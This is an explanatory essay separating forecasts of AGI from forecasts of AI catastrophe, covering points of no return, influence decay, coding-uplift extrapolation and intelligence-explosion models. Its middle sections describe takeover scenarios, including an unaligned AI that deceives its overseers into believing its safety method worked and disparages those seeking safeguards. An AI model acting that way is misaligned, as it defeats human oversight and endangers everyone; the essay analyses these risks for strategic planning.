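# Timelines to AGI and timelines to AI catastrophe: why they differ and what each means for strategy

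## What do forecasts of AGI and forecasts of catastrophe each predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches capable humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Researchers, AI companies and professional forecasters publish such timelines, and much of the interest in them comes from a worry that AGI could lead to humans losing control of the world to AI systems, or dying out. A timeline to catastrophe is a forecast of when that would happen, if it happens at all.

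People easily confuse forecasts of AGI with forecasts of catastrophe. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* covered a revised forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast put superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) at 2034. It gave no date for the destruction of humanity, as the article itself mentions.

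Takeoff is the period from AGI to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff is a short one. Transformative AI is a looser term for any AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This could include a world where people are healthy but have permanently lost all say over their future.

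### How the definition moves the date

Under some definitions, AGI may already exist. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, more or less met that standard. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She wrote that the model could not yet do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine profitably, but that she would not argue very hard over such a vague term.

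Other definitions push the date into the next century. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compare two answers from a single 2023 survey of AI researchers. Asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, the researchers gave a median of 2047. Asked about the full automation of labour, they gave 2116. That is a difference of 69 years, and it is a strange one, because an occupation is made up of tasks: machines that could do every task could do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to economic deployment, which takes longer than invention. But the survey's instructions for both questions were to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption, so the wording probably did most of the work. (Sarma and colleagues list the same difference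 as a framing effect elsewhere in their report.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition of AGI that is easier to check. It required an AI system on sale that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, AGI reaches a 50% probability somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

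Conditions like this are common, and headlines often omit them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026 they clarified that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who accepts their whole model but expects serious regulation would therefore expect AGI later than those dates.

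Forecasts also differ in whether they refer to the first working system in a laboratory, its widespread use, or its measurable effects on society. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag for AI could be much shorter.

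### Reading a forecast

Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over many years rather than picking one. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the chance reaches 10% to the year by which it reaches 90%, leaving a 20% chance that the event falls outside it.

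Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, has a median of 2038 for transformative AI. His 80% interval, which he gave in 2026, runs from 3 to 100 years, or from about 2029 to about 2126. It extends nine years before the median and 88 years after it. Long right tails like this are normal in this field, and they make any single number misleading, because someone who hears "2038" will probably imagine a few years either side.

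The mode and the median can also differ in a distribution of this shape. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AGI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his median was 2030.

Ord's threshold sits between the two kinds of timeline. He means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold for planning, because most plans to make AI go well need to produce results before that point. Its weakness is that people could argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over, just as they argue about AGI now. Ord accepts this, but replies that if he used a crisp milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how it relates to the deadline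 he cares about. His date marks when a takeover becomes possible, and the takeover itself could come later or never.

### The events that can each have a date

Several events lie between an AI that can do a professional's job and the end of humanity, and forecasters can predict a separate date for each.

| Event | What is true from that date |
|---|---|
| AGI | AI matches capable humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
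| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at those tasks |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and machines could maintain and reproduce themselves if every human died |
| Point of no return | People trying to prevent a catastrophe can no longer reduce its probability much |
| AI takeover | AI systems control the world against human wishes |
| Mass death | A large share of humanity has died |
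| Permanent loss of control | Humans have lost their influence over the future and cannot regain it |

The events in these rows need not happen in the order listed. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return could come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion before it is general under any definition, so a catastrophe could precede AGI.

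AI systems could take over before or after they become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it plausible that they could control the world while still depending on humans for key physical work. At that stage, they could not kill everyone and survive, because nobody would be left to run the power stations and chip factories. That dependence would constrain AI systems that act to preserve themselves, but it would not stop a person from using AI to build a pathogen.

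The date of a takeover also doesn't determine when, or whether, people die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time, and would kill around half of the people then alive in expectation. He counts any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the percentages deserve little trust, but takeover and death would need separate forecasts even if the numbers changed.

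Some of the events may never happen. AI progress could stall between AGI and superintelligence, and a superintelligence that does what people want would have no reason to take over.

### When, whether and how long after

Talk about AI timelines often runs three questions together: when AGI arrives, whether a catastrophe follows, and how long after AGI it comes. A little notation helps to keep them apart. Let *A* be the year in which AGI arrives and *G* the gap, in years, between AGI and the catastrophe, which is negative if the catastrophe comes first. Let *p* be the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. Then

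P(catastrophe by year *t*) = *p* × P(*A* + *G* ≤ *t*, given that a catastrophe happens).

An AGI timeline is a distribution for *A*. A probability of doom, or "p(doom)", is *p* alone if it comes without a date. Nobody can turn the two into a forecast of when disaster would strike without some view about *G*. (The distribution of *A* in the formula may also differ from a forecaster's ordinary AGI timeline, since an AGI that arrives early, with less preparation, may be more dangerous.)

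In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts when AGI will arrive separately from whether AI will want to eliminate humanity. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He defines the point of no return as the point where humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that it comes less than 3 years after AGI, a 50% chance of less than 10 years and a 75% chance of less than 50. He puts the chance that the first AIs past that point will want to eliminate humanity at 20%, an estimate he could change without changing his timelines.

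His median date for a point of no return is probably later than 2044, the sum of his median AGI date and his median gap. When two independent quantities both have long right tails, the median of their sum is usually larger than the sum of their medians.

Two people who agree that AGI is five years away can still disagree by decades about when the danger peaks. Suppose that Ann and Ben both expect AGI in 2031 and both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Ann expects a takeoff lasting a few months, followed quickly by an AI takeover, so nearly all of her 20% falls before 2035. Ben expects AI to push humans out of the economy and the state over two generations, so hardly any of his 20% falls before 2050. Ann and Ben would give the same answers to a survey that covered only AGI timelines and p(doom).

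Some evidence suggests that experts think the risk is spread out in this way. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked experts to consider a scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Even assuming human-level AI by 2030, about half of the risk through 2100 came after 2050. These are medians across a panel, so they may not match how any single expert spreads the risk over time. The question also covered only deaths, which leaves out futures where humans survive but lose power.

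### Which catastrophe?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people who estimate the chance of "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the risk of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years at 14.4% on average, though the review describes this figure as the risk of extinction. Individual estimates ranged from effectively zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

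Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints:

- **Irreversible civilisational collapse.** Humans may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasts for centuries does not count if recovery remains possible, and recovery need not bring back today's institutions.
- **Permanent disempowerment.** Humans lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, along with any realistic means of getting it back. They might be numerous and prosperous all the while. Delegating decisions to machines falls short of this as long as people can still reverse the arrangement.
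- **Extinction.** No living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.

An argument for one endpoint does not establish another. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked every global institution would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. The endpoints can also overlap, and they have no fixed order. For this reason the probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability of the union of the three events:

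P(*E*) = P(extinction ∪ irreversible collapse ∪ permanent disempowerment).

Simply adding the three probabilities would count some futures twice, and estimates that cover different periods cannot go into the same sum.

Alexander's figures vary a good deal with the choice of endpoint. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way. Assuming that AIs that want to eliminate humanity always succeed, the chance of elimination is 20% and the chance of any existential catastrophe is 20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%. Either figure could be reported as his p(doom).

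Extinction would have a clear date, the day the last human died. Collapse and disempowerment are harder to date because they are existential only if they are permanent, and permanence depends on what can still happen afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a society's failure to recover by a particular year does not prove that it never will. People could live for decades after their collapse or disempowerment became permanent without knowing that it had.

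## When would it be too late to prevent a catastrophe?

The chance to prevent an AI takeover could end long before the takeover itself. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, called this deadline the point of no return and defined it as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk".

Kokotajlo had noticed that AI timelines often came up when people discussed their careers. A career plan that takes many years to produce results looks bad if AI will have taken over by then. He accepted this reasoning but thought it relied on the wrong date. He argued that it could be too late to prevent a takeover years before AI systems reach the position people usually imagine, with political control of the world and a monopoly on violence.

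The post quotes Toby Ord making the same point about existential risks in general. The effects of climate change, for example, may lag so far behind their causes that people pass the point of no return well before the worst damage. Ord therefore recommends planning around "the time when you can do something about it" rather than when the disaster occurs.

### Three ways to be too late

In Kokotajlo's first example, a developer has built a superhuman AGI and is keeping it contained because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. One of them deploys an unaligned AGI, and nothing can oppose it except another unaligned AGI. That AGI might take years to conquer the world, but people would have lost their chance to prevent it while the first system was still contained. This example requires that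 the rivals are close behind, that they can't be persuaded or stopped, and that the alignment problem is too hard to solve in the time left.

His second example has no superhuman AI. Companies build many weak and narrow AI systems into the economy, which begin to drive a slow takeoff. The systems' capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. By then AI is making so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow it down or keep it out of positions of power. People wish they had done more safety research, or built a political movement, when the opposition was weaker.

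In the second example, humans could still physically switch everything off but have lost the political will to do it. Political will can return: if AI put millions of people out of work, voters might elect a government that promised to restrict it. The example is a point of no return only if something prevents such a reversal, perhaps companies or AI systems that have become too powerful for any government to challenge.

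In the third example, AI is good at changing people's minds but not yet very capable otherwise. Powerful factions have more money and data than the people worried about AI risk, so they have better persuasion tools. Public debate becomes so tribal that neither AI projects nor governments will take the risk seriously. The people working on the problem may also fall out with one another, or get worse at telling what is true. A takeover could still be decades away at that point. The example assumes that AI persuasion can damage the reasoning of whole institutions, which is a much larger effect than winning arguments with individuals.

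### The follow-up scenarios

In December 2020 Kokotajlo gave more detailed scenarios in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued against the common practice of using economic growth to measure AI progress. Some AI capabilities will speed up the world economy after a delay, and some, possibly different ones, could bring about a point of no return after another delay. He saw no good reason to expect the speedup and the point of no return to happen together.

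He also gave reasons why the economy might take longer to speed up. Faster world growth requires designing and testing new products, building factories, and probably making AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive for that, but it could lead a political faction from behind the scenes. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, in which case its abilities would barely show up in economic statistics.

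Kokotajlo thought an unaligned AI might only have to neutralise its opposition, which is much easier than seizing power. If the method used to make a system safe has failed, the system needs the people in charge to believe that the method worked and that anyone asking for more safeguards is paranoid. Some prominent people will probably be saying this already, so the AI only has to support them. Delay then helps the AI. A company or government that dismissed the risk could win the same argument using AI that has no goals of its own.

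These are stories, and a long list of them isn't strong evidence that any one is likely. Kokotajlo said his arguments were not conclusive and that the point of no return could instead come years after growth accelerates.

### Working out when to start

A project only helps if it takes effect before the deadline, so

latest start = deadline − time the project needs to take effect.

Suppose an AI takeover would happen in 2036, but the point of no return is 2030. A project that needs five years would have to start by 2025 to finish in time. Someone who counted back from the takeover instead would think they could start as late as 2031, a year after the point of no return.

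If these dates were right, the end of 2026 would already be too late to begin the five-year project, although a three-year project could still finish in time. The time in the formula has to run until the work changes something, which includes the time other people take to read a book or adopt a new safety technique.

### Does influence run out on a single date?

A critic in the comments under *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a particular means of intervening. In the critic's example, a falling 1 kg ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. If the only available net can stop a ball with up to 9.8 units, the point of no return comes one second after the drop. A net twice as strong moves that point to two seconds. Since the point of no return depends on the net, it would be a mistake to treat it as fixed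 when deciding how strong a net to buy.

The critic also expected influence to be lost gradually, with no identifiable moment when everything went wrong. A pessimist about alignment should think that much of it is already gone, some lost when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on the problem.

Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return depends on who is planning, and offered to label it a toy model if he revised the post, but he didn't think the criticism affected his main argument. His original text had already allowed for a gradual loss of control over several years. He also said he was measuring influence against the amount people have today, so earlier losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when most of today's influence is gone.

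The critic seems right that a date is only an approximation, and Kokotajlo seems right that the approximation is useful, since influence may shrink well before any takeover. A curve can express both points. Let *I*(*t*) be the fraction of today's influence that remains at time *t*, which equals 1 today. A project that takes effect at time *t* is worth *I*(*t*) times what it would be worth if it took effect now.

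Suppose influence halves every three years from the start of 2027, and someone must choose between a two-year project that would be worth 100 units with today's influence and a five-year project that would be worth 300. The shorter project is worth about 63 units when it finishes, and the longer one about 94. Someone who used a single deadline of 2030 would value the longer project at nothing and reject it.

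The shorter project becomes the better choice if influence declines fast enough. If influence halves every year, the shorter project is worth 25 units and the longer one only about 9. The two are equal when influence halves roughly every 1.9 years. Because the decline is smooth, there is no latest start date, but each year of delay reduces a project's value, by about a fifth if influence halves every three years.

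The date of the point of no return also depends on how people interpret the word "much" in its definition. With a three-year halving time, half of today's influence is gone by the start of 2030 and nine-tenths by about the start of 2037, so two people who agree on the whole curve could still choose dates seven years apart.

The calculation is similar if influence is lost suddenly on an unknown date *D*. The expected influence remaining at time *t* is then P(*D* > *t*), which also falls smoothly. Ord reasons this way about whether to begin projects that take many years. Living through a sudden loss would still be different from living through a gradual one, because people who still have influence in 2032 would have all of it.

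Influence could also rise before it falls. People working on AI risk today lack some of the information they need because they are trying to prevent failures in systems that don't exist yet. They will know more in a few years, and a small AI disaster could make governments more willing to act. Influence may also be concentrated in a few decisions, such as whether to deploy a particular model or pass a particular law, and effort may achieve little in the long periods between them.

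### Whose deadline?

The "we" in Kokotajlo's definition can be a large group or, as he later confirmed, a single person, so different people will have different points of no return.

In his example of the contained AGI, if rival developers are a year from deploying their own, a researcher who needs three years to find a working alignment technique is already too late. A government that can legally close data centres or seize chips may still have time to stop developers within its borders. If the rivals are abroad, it may need another government to act as well. A group can do anything that one of its members can do, so the group's point of no return can't come before any member's.

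A researcher who can still persuade that government hasn't reached a personal point of no return either. It is too late for three years of technical work to help, so it may be time to start briefing officials instead.

A definition of "too late" is useful for planning only if it is limited to actions that people know how to take and might realistically take. If it counted every possible action, it would never be too late, because someone could in principle sit down at a computer tomorrow and type out the program for a safe superintelligence.

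Influence can also end for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a US president who leaves office in January 2029 loses the legal powers of the job. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of AGI arriving during the current presidential term and a 35% chance of it arriving during the next, so the officials who matter most may not have been elected yet. Kokotajlo also added a note to his post mentioning other points of no return, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and a decision about graduate school should take account of those too.

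### Why the date is hard to see

Forecasting AGI mainly requires predicting what AI will be able to do. Forecasting the point of no return also requires estimating how fast people could respond and what response would work. Nobody knows whether making a superhuman AI safe would take two more years of research or twenty. If AGI arrives in 2035 and the research takes twenty years, it is already too late to finish in time unless AGI is delayed. If the research takes two years, it could start as late as 2033. The difficulty of the technical problem can therefore move the deadline by many years without changing the AGI timeline.

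People might also pass the point of no return without noticing. In the example of the contained AGI, only one company might have the crucial information. In the persuasion example, the people who ought to notice are the ones whose judgement has suffered. Ord thinks the uncertainty about transformative AI is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, and expects only the bluntest responses to be available by then.

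Historians might not be able to identify the point of no return in hindsight either. They could record the date of an AI takeover, which would be a physical event, but the point of no return depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently, and even perfect records wouldn't show that.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that by 1700 it was fairly clear that Europeans would come to dominate the world, and that other peoples could do little to change this. World economic growth really picked up only around 1850, so anyone watching the growth figures would have noticed about 150 years too late. But he didn't give a year for the point of no return, saying only that the outcome was unclear at some earlier time, perhaps in 1000, and that changing it would have been a lot harder in 1700 than in 1000 or 1500. Even 1700 is open to dispute,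 since the Qing emperors then ruled China and the Mughal emperors ruled most of India. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this historical analogy.

### Can anyone measure it?

Ord chose his threshold for transformative AI with deadlines in mind. He also suggested another rough marker, the point where AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable. A commenter on his 2026 essay pressed him to use milestones that people can verify. The commenter added that Ord's markers could arrive at quite different times, and that it is hard to tell whether someone without a job is permanently unemployable or just unemployed. Markers like these might become less useful as AI approaches them.

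Ord knew of no crisp definition of the point by which people must have solved alignment or paused AI development. He added that a crisp milestone can draw attention to details that don't matter. For example, anyone forecasting when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs has to worry about the last 1%. Humans might keep some of those jobs because the law requires someone to be responsible or clients want a personal relationship. That could delay the milestone by years without making AI any less dangerous.

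Elsewhere, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say at which step they entered it, but they can see it from the valley and know to pack ropes. This is a fair defence of using vague terms to plan years ahead, but it is less helpful to a government writing a law that takes effect when AI reaches a certain level.

Verifiable measures can be misleading. Statisticians can measure world GDP, but if Kokotajlo is right, it might not start to accelerate until years after the point of no return. He preferred to start with a definition that captures what matters and then do the hard work of making it precise.

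Forecasters can partly answer this question by naming an actor, an action and a size of effect, then estimating the last date on which that action by that actor would still have that effect. For example, they could estimate the last year in which a new US licensing law could come into force before any American company trains an AI that is better than its own researchers. They can study how long it takes to pass and implement a law, and could later check when a company trained such a system. Whether the law would have reduced the risk remains a matter of judgement.

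Nobody can score a forecast of the point of no return the way they could score a forecast of a well-defined AGI milestone, by checking whether the milestone arrived when predicted. Forecasters therefore can't build up a track record of predicting the point of no return.

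## How are the dates of AGI and superintelligence forecast?

Forecasters mostly date AGI either by extending a measurable trend until it reaches the level of ability they care about or by asking a panel of experts for their best guesses. To date superintelligence, they also need to estimate how long the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence would last, which depends mainly on how much AI can speed up AI research.

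### Extrapolating programmers' speed

The AI Futures Project first forecasts a milestone short of AGI, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Until the summer of 2026, the group forecast its arrival using time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes these measurements.

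Time horizons had been doubling every few months, but nobody knew how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his guess for the required horizon from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, that change alone moves the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder about six months earlier.

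In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched their preferred method to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. At an uplift of 1, AI makes no difference. The simple version of their method therefore tracks uplift minus 1, the extra speed, and assumes that it grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

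Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed (the uplift minus 1). Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

Now suppose that uplift today is only 1.2. The extra speed has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which is 95-fold and takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 months. The date moves back a year, to May 2029. Other plausible inputs move it by similar amounts:

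| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Months to wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The group's full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more coding tasks, and it tracks how fast companies add staff and computing power. Its results are similar to those of the simple formula.

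### Where do the inputs come from?

The lowest figures for current uplift come from experiments with open-source developers. In early 2025, METR found that tasks took developers 19% longer when they used AI. METR (2026) reported in February that, in a later round, developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Those results correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, and both are statistically compatible with no speed-up. They are probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value.

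People who estimate their own uplift give much higher numbers. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One reason for such a difference is that people use AI to write code that previously wasn't worth the effort, and most of that code has little value. METR (2026) also suggests that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. Anthropic could therefore produce many times more code without doing research much faster.

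The doubling time relies on self-reports too. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

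If staff always overstate their extra speed by the same proportion, the starting point will be too high but the doubling time will be right. If the error grows as people become more enthusiastic, the doubling time will be too short. The respondents to METR's May survey remembered an uplift in value of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 by March 2027. That implies a doubling time for the extra value of about 7 months in the past year and about 20 months in the next. Putting 20 months into the formula would move the Automated Coder to 2033. The respondents were estimating the value of their work, which isn't the same as coding speed, but their forecast still gives reason to doubt that the recent pace will hold.

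No company has ever had an uplift of 20, so that input is also a guess. An error in it matters less because the formula uses its logarithm. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only three or four months.

The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue and compared real events with the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's estimates for the different methods led to nearly the same date, which he found striking. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All of these dates, like the group's dates for AGI, assume that no government slows development.

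### The November revision

The August forecast lasted less than three months. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR staff access to internal data for the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of that acceleration.

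Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4.

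Some of the speed-up may have little to do with automated research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

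The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors give a 35–65% chance that AGI, by the group's definition, will arrive before 2028.

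They reached 2027 by several methods. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives a date between July and the end of 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on information from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

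The authors also could not say with confidence why their earlier model had failed. That model gave a 4% probability to what happened, so a new starting point alone would not fix it, and its replacement is probably less reliable than the precise dates suggest.

### Why did another panel say 2050?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder was 2028.

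The Automated Coder has to replace the programmers at one company, while the institute's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on whichever occupation takes AI the longest to master. An AI could write all of Anthropic's code years before it could do the work of a good diplomat or trial lawyer. The panel also had to allow for regulation and other disruptions that the AI Futures Project deliberately leaves out.

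If someone expects powerful AI within a few years, even a small change to the definition can double or triple the median wait, as Cotra pointed out in *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026). She considers AI research fully automated when a company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. A much weaker milestone is reached when AI could first make any progress without people. Farming hasn't reached even the weaker milestone, since tractors would stand idle if every farm worker disappeared.

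Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ, though. The AI Futures Project's definition of AGI is similar to the institute's, but stricter in requiring AI to match top experts. The project still thinks AGI may well arrive before 2028, more than 20 years before the panel's median. The panel gave its answers in April and May, before METR's assessment, and some members may have changed their forecasts since. But the two groups probably also disagree about how quickly AI that is good at AI research would become good at everything else.

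### When would AI research speed itself up?

Better AI could do more AI research, which would produce still better AI. Companies might be able to repeat this cycle many times by improving software alone, without more chips. People call this a software-only singularity or, more loosely, an intelligence explosion. Whether each cycle would be faster than the last depends on how much harder it becomes to find improvements.

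Software progress needs researchers, who think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computing power to run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Adding a term for diminishing returns gives

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 ÷ *S*^*d*.

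Here *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is research labour, *C* is the computing power available for experiments and *k* is a constant. *d* measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *S*. If *C* stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(0.55 − *d*). Progress accelerates if *d* is less than 0.55 and slows down if it is more. If experiments needed no computing power, leaving labour as the only input, progress would accelerate whenever *d* was less than 1.

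If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and *d* is 0.4, each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before, and ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take a little over three years. If *d* is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before, and ten take more than eight years. Nobody knows *d* precisely enough to say which case is closer to reality.

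The formula also leaves out some delays. An improved training method helps only after a company has trained a model with it, which takes time however clever the researchers are. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. To allow for possible delays that no model includes, Halstead set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AGI in a quarter of his simulations.

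Progress could speed up again if AI also improved the design and production of chips, because *C* would then grow, which could compensate for a high *d*. Halstead thinks that including this effect would make it quite unlikely that AGI would arrive more than five years after an Automated Coder. New chip factories take years to build today, so this effect would probably come later than the software one.

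*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the software loop would go far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's doubt about the software loop is the main reason his median date for full automation is as late as 2040.

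### Has the feedback loop started?

METR's estimate implies that AI is helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress comes from better software and more computing power for training. If training compute grew at its usual rate while the rate of overall progress doubled, software progress must have more than doubled its rate, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to about 10 times.

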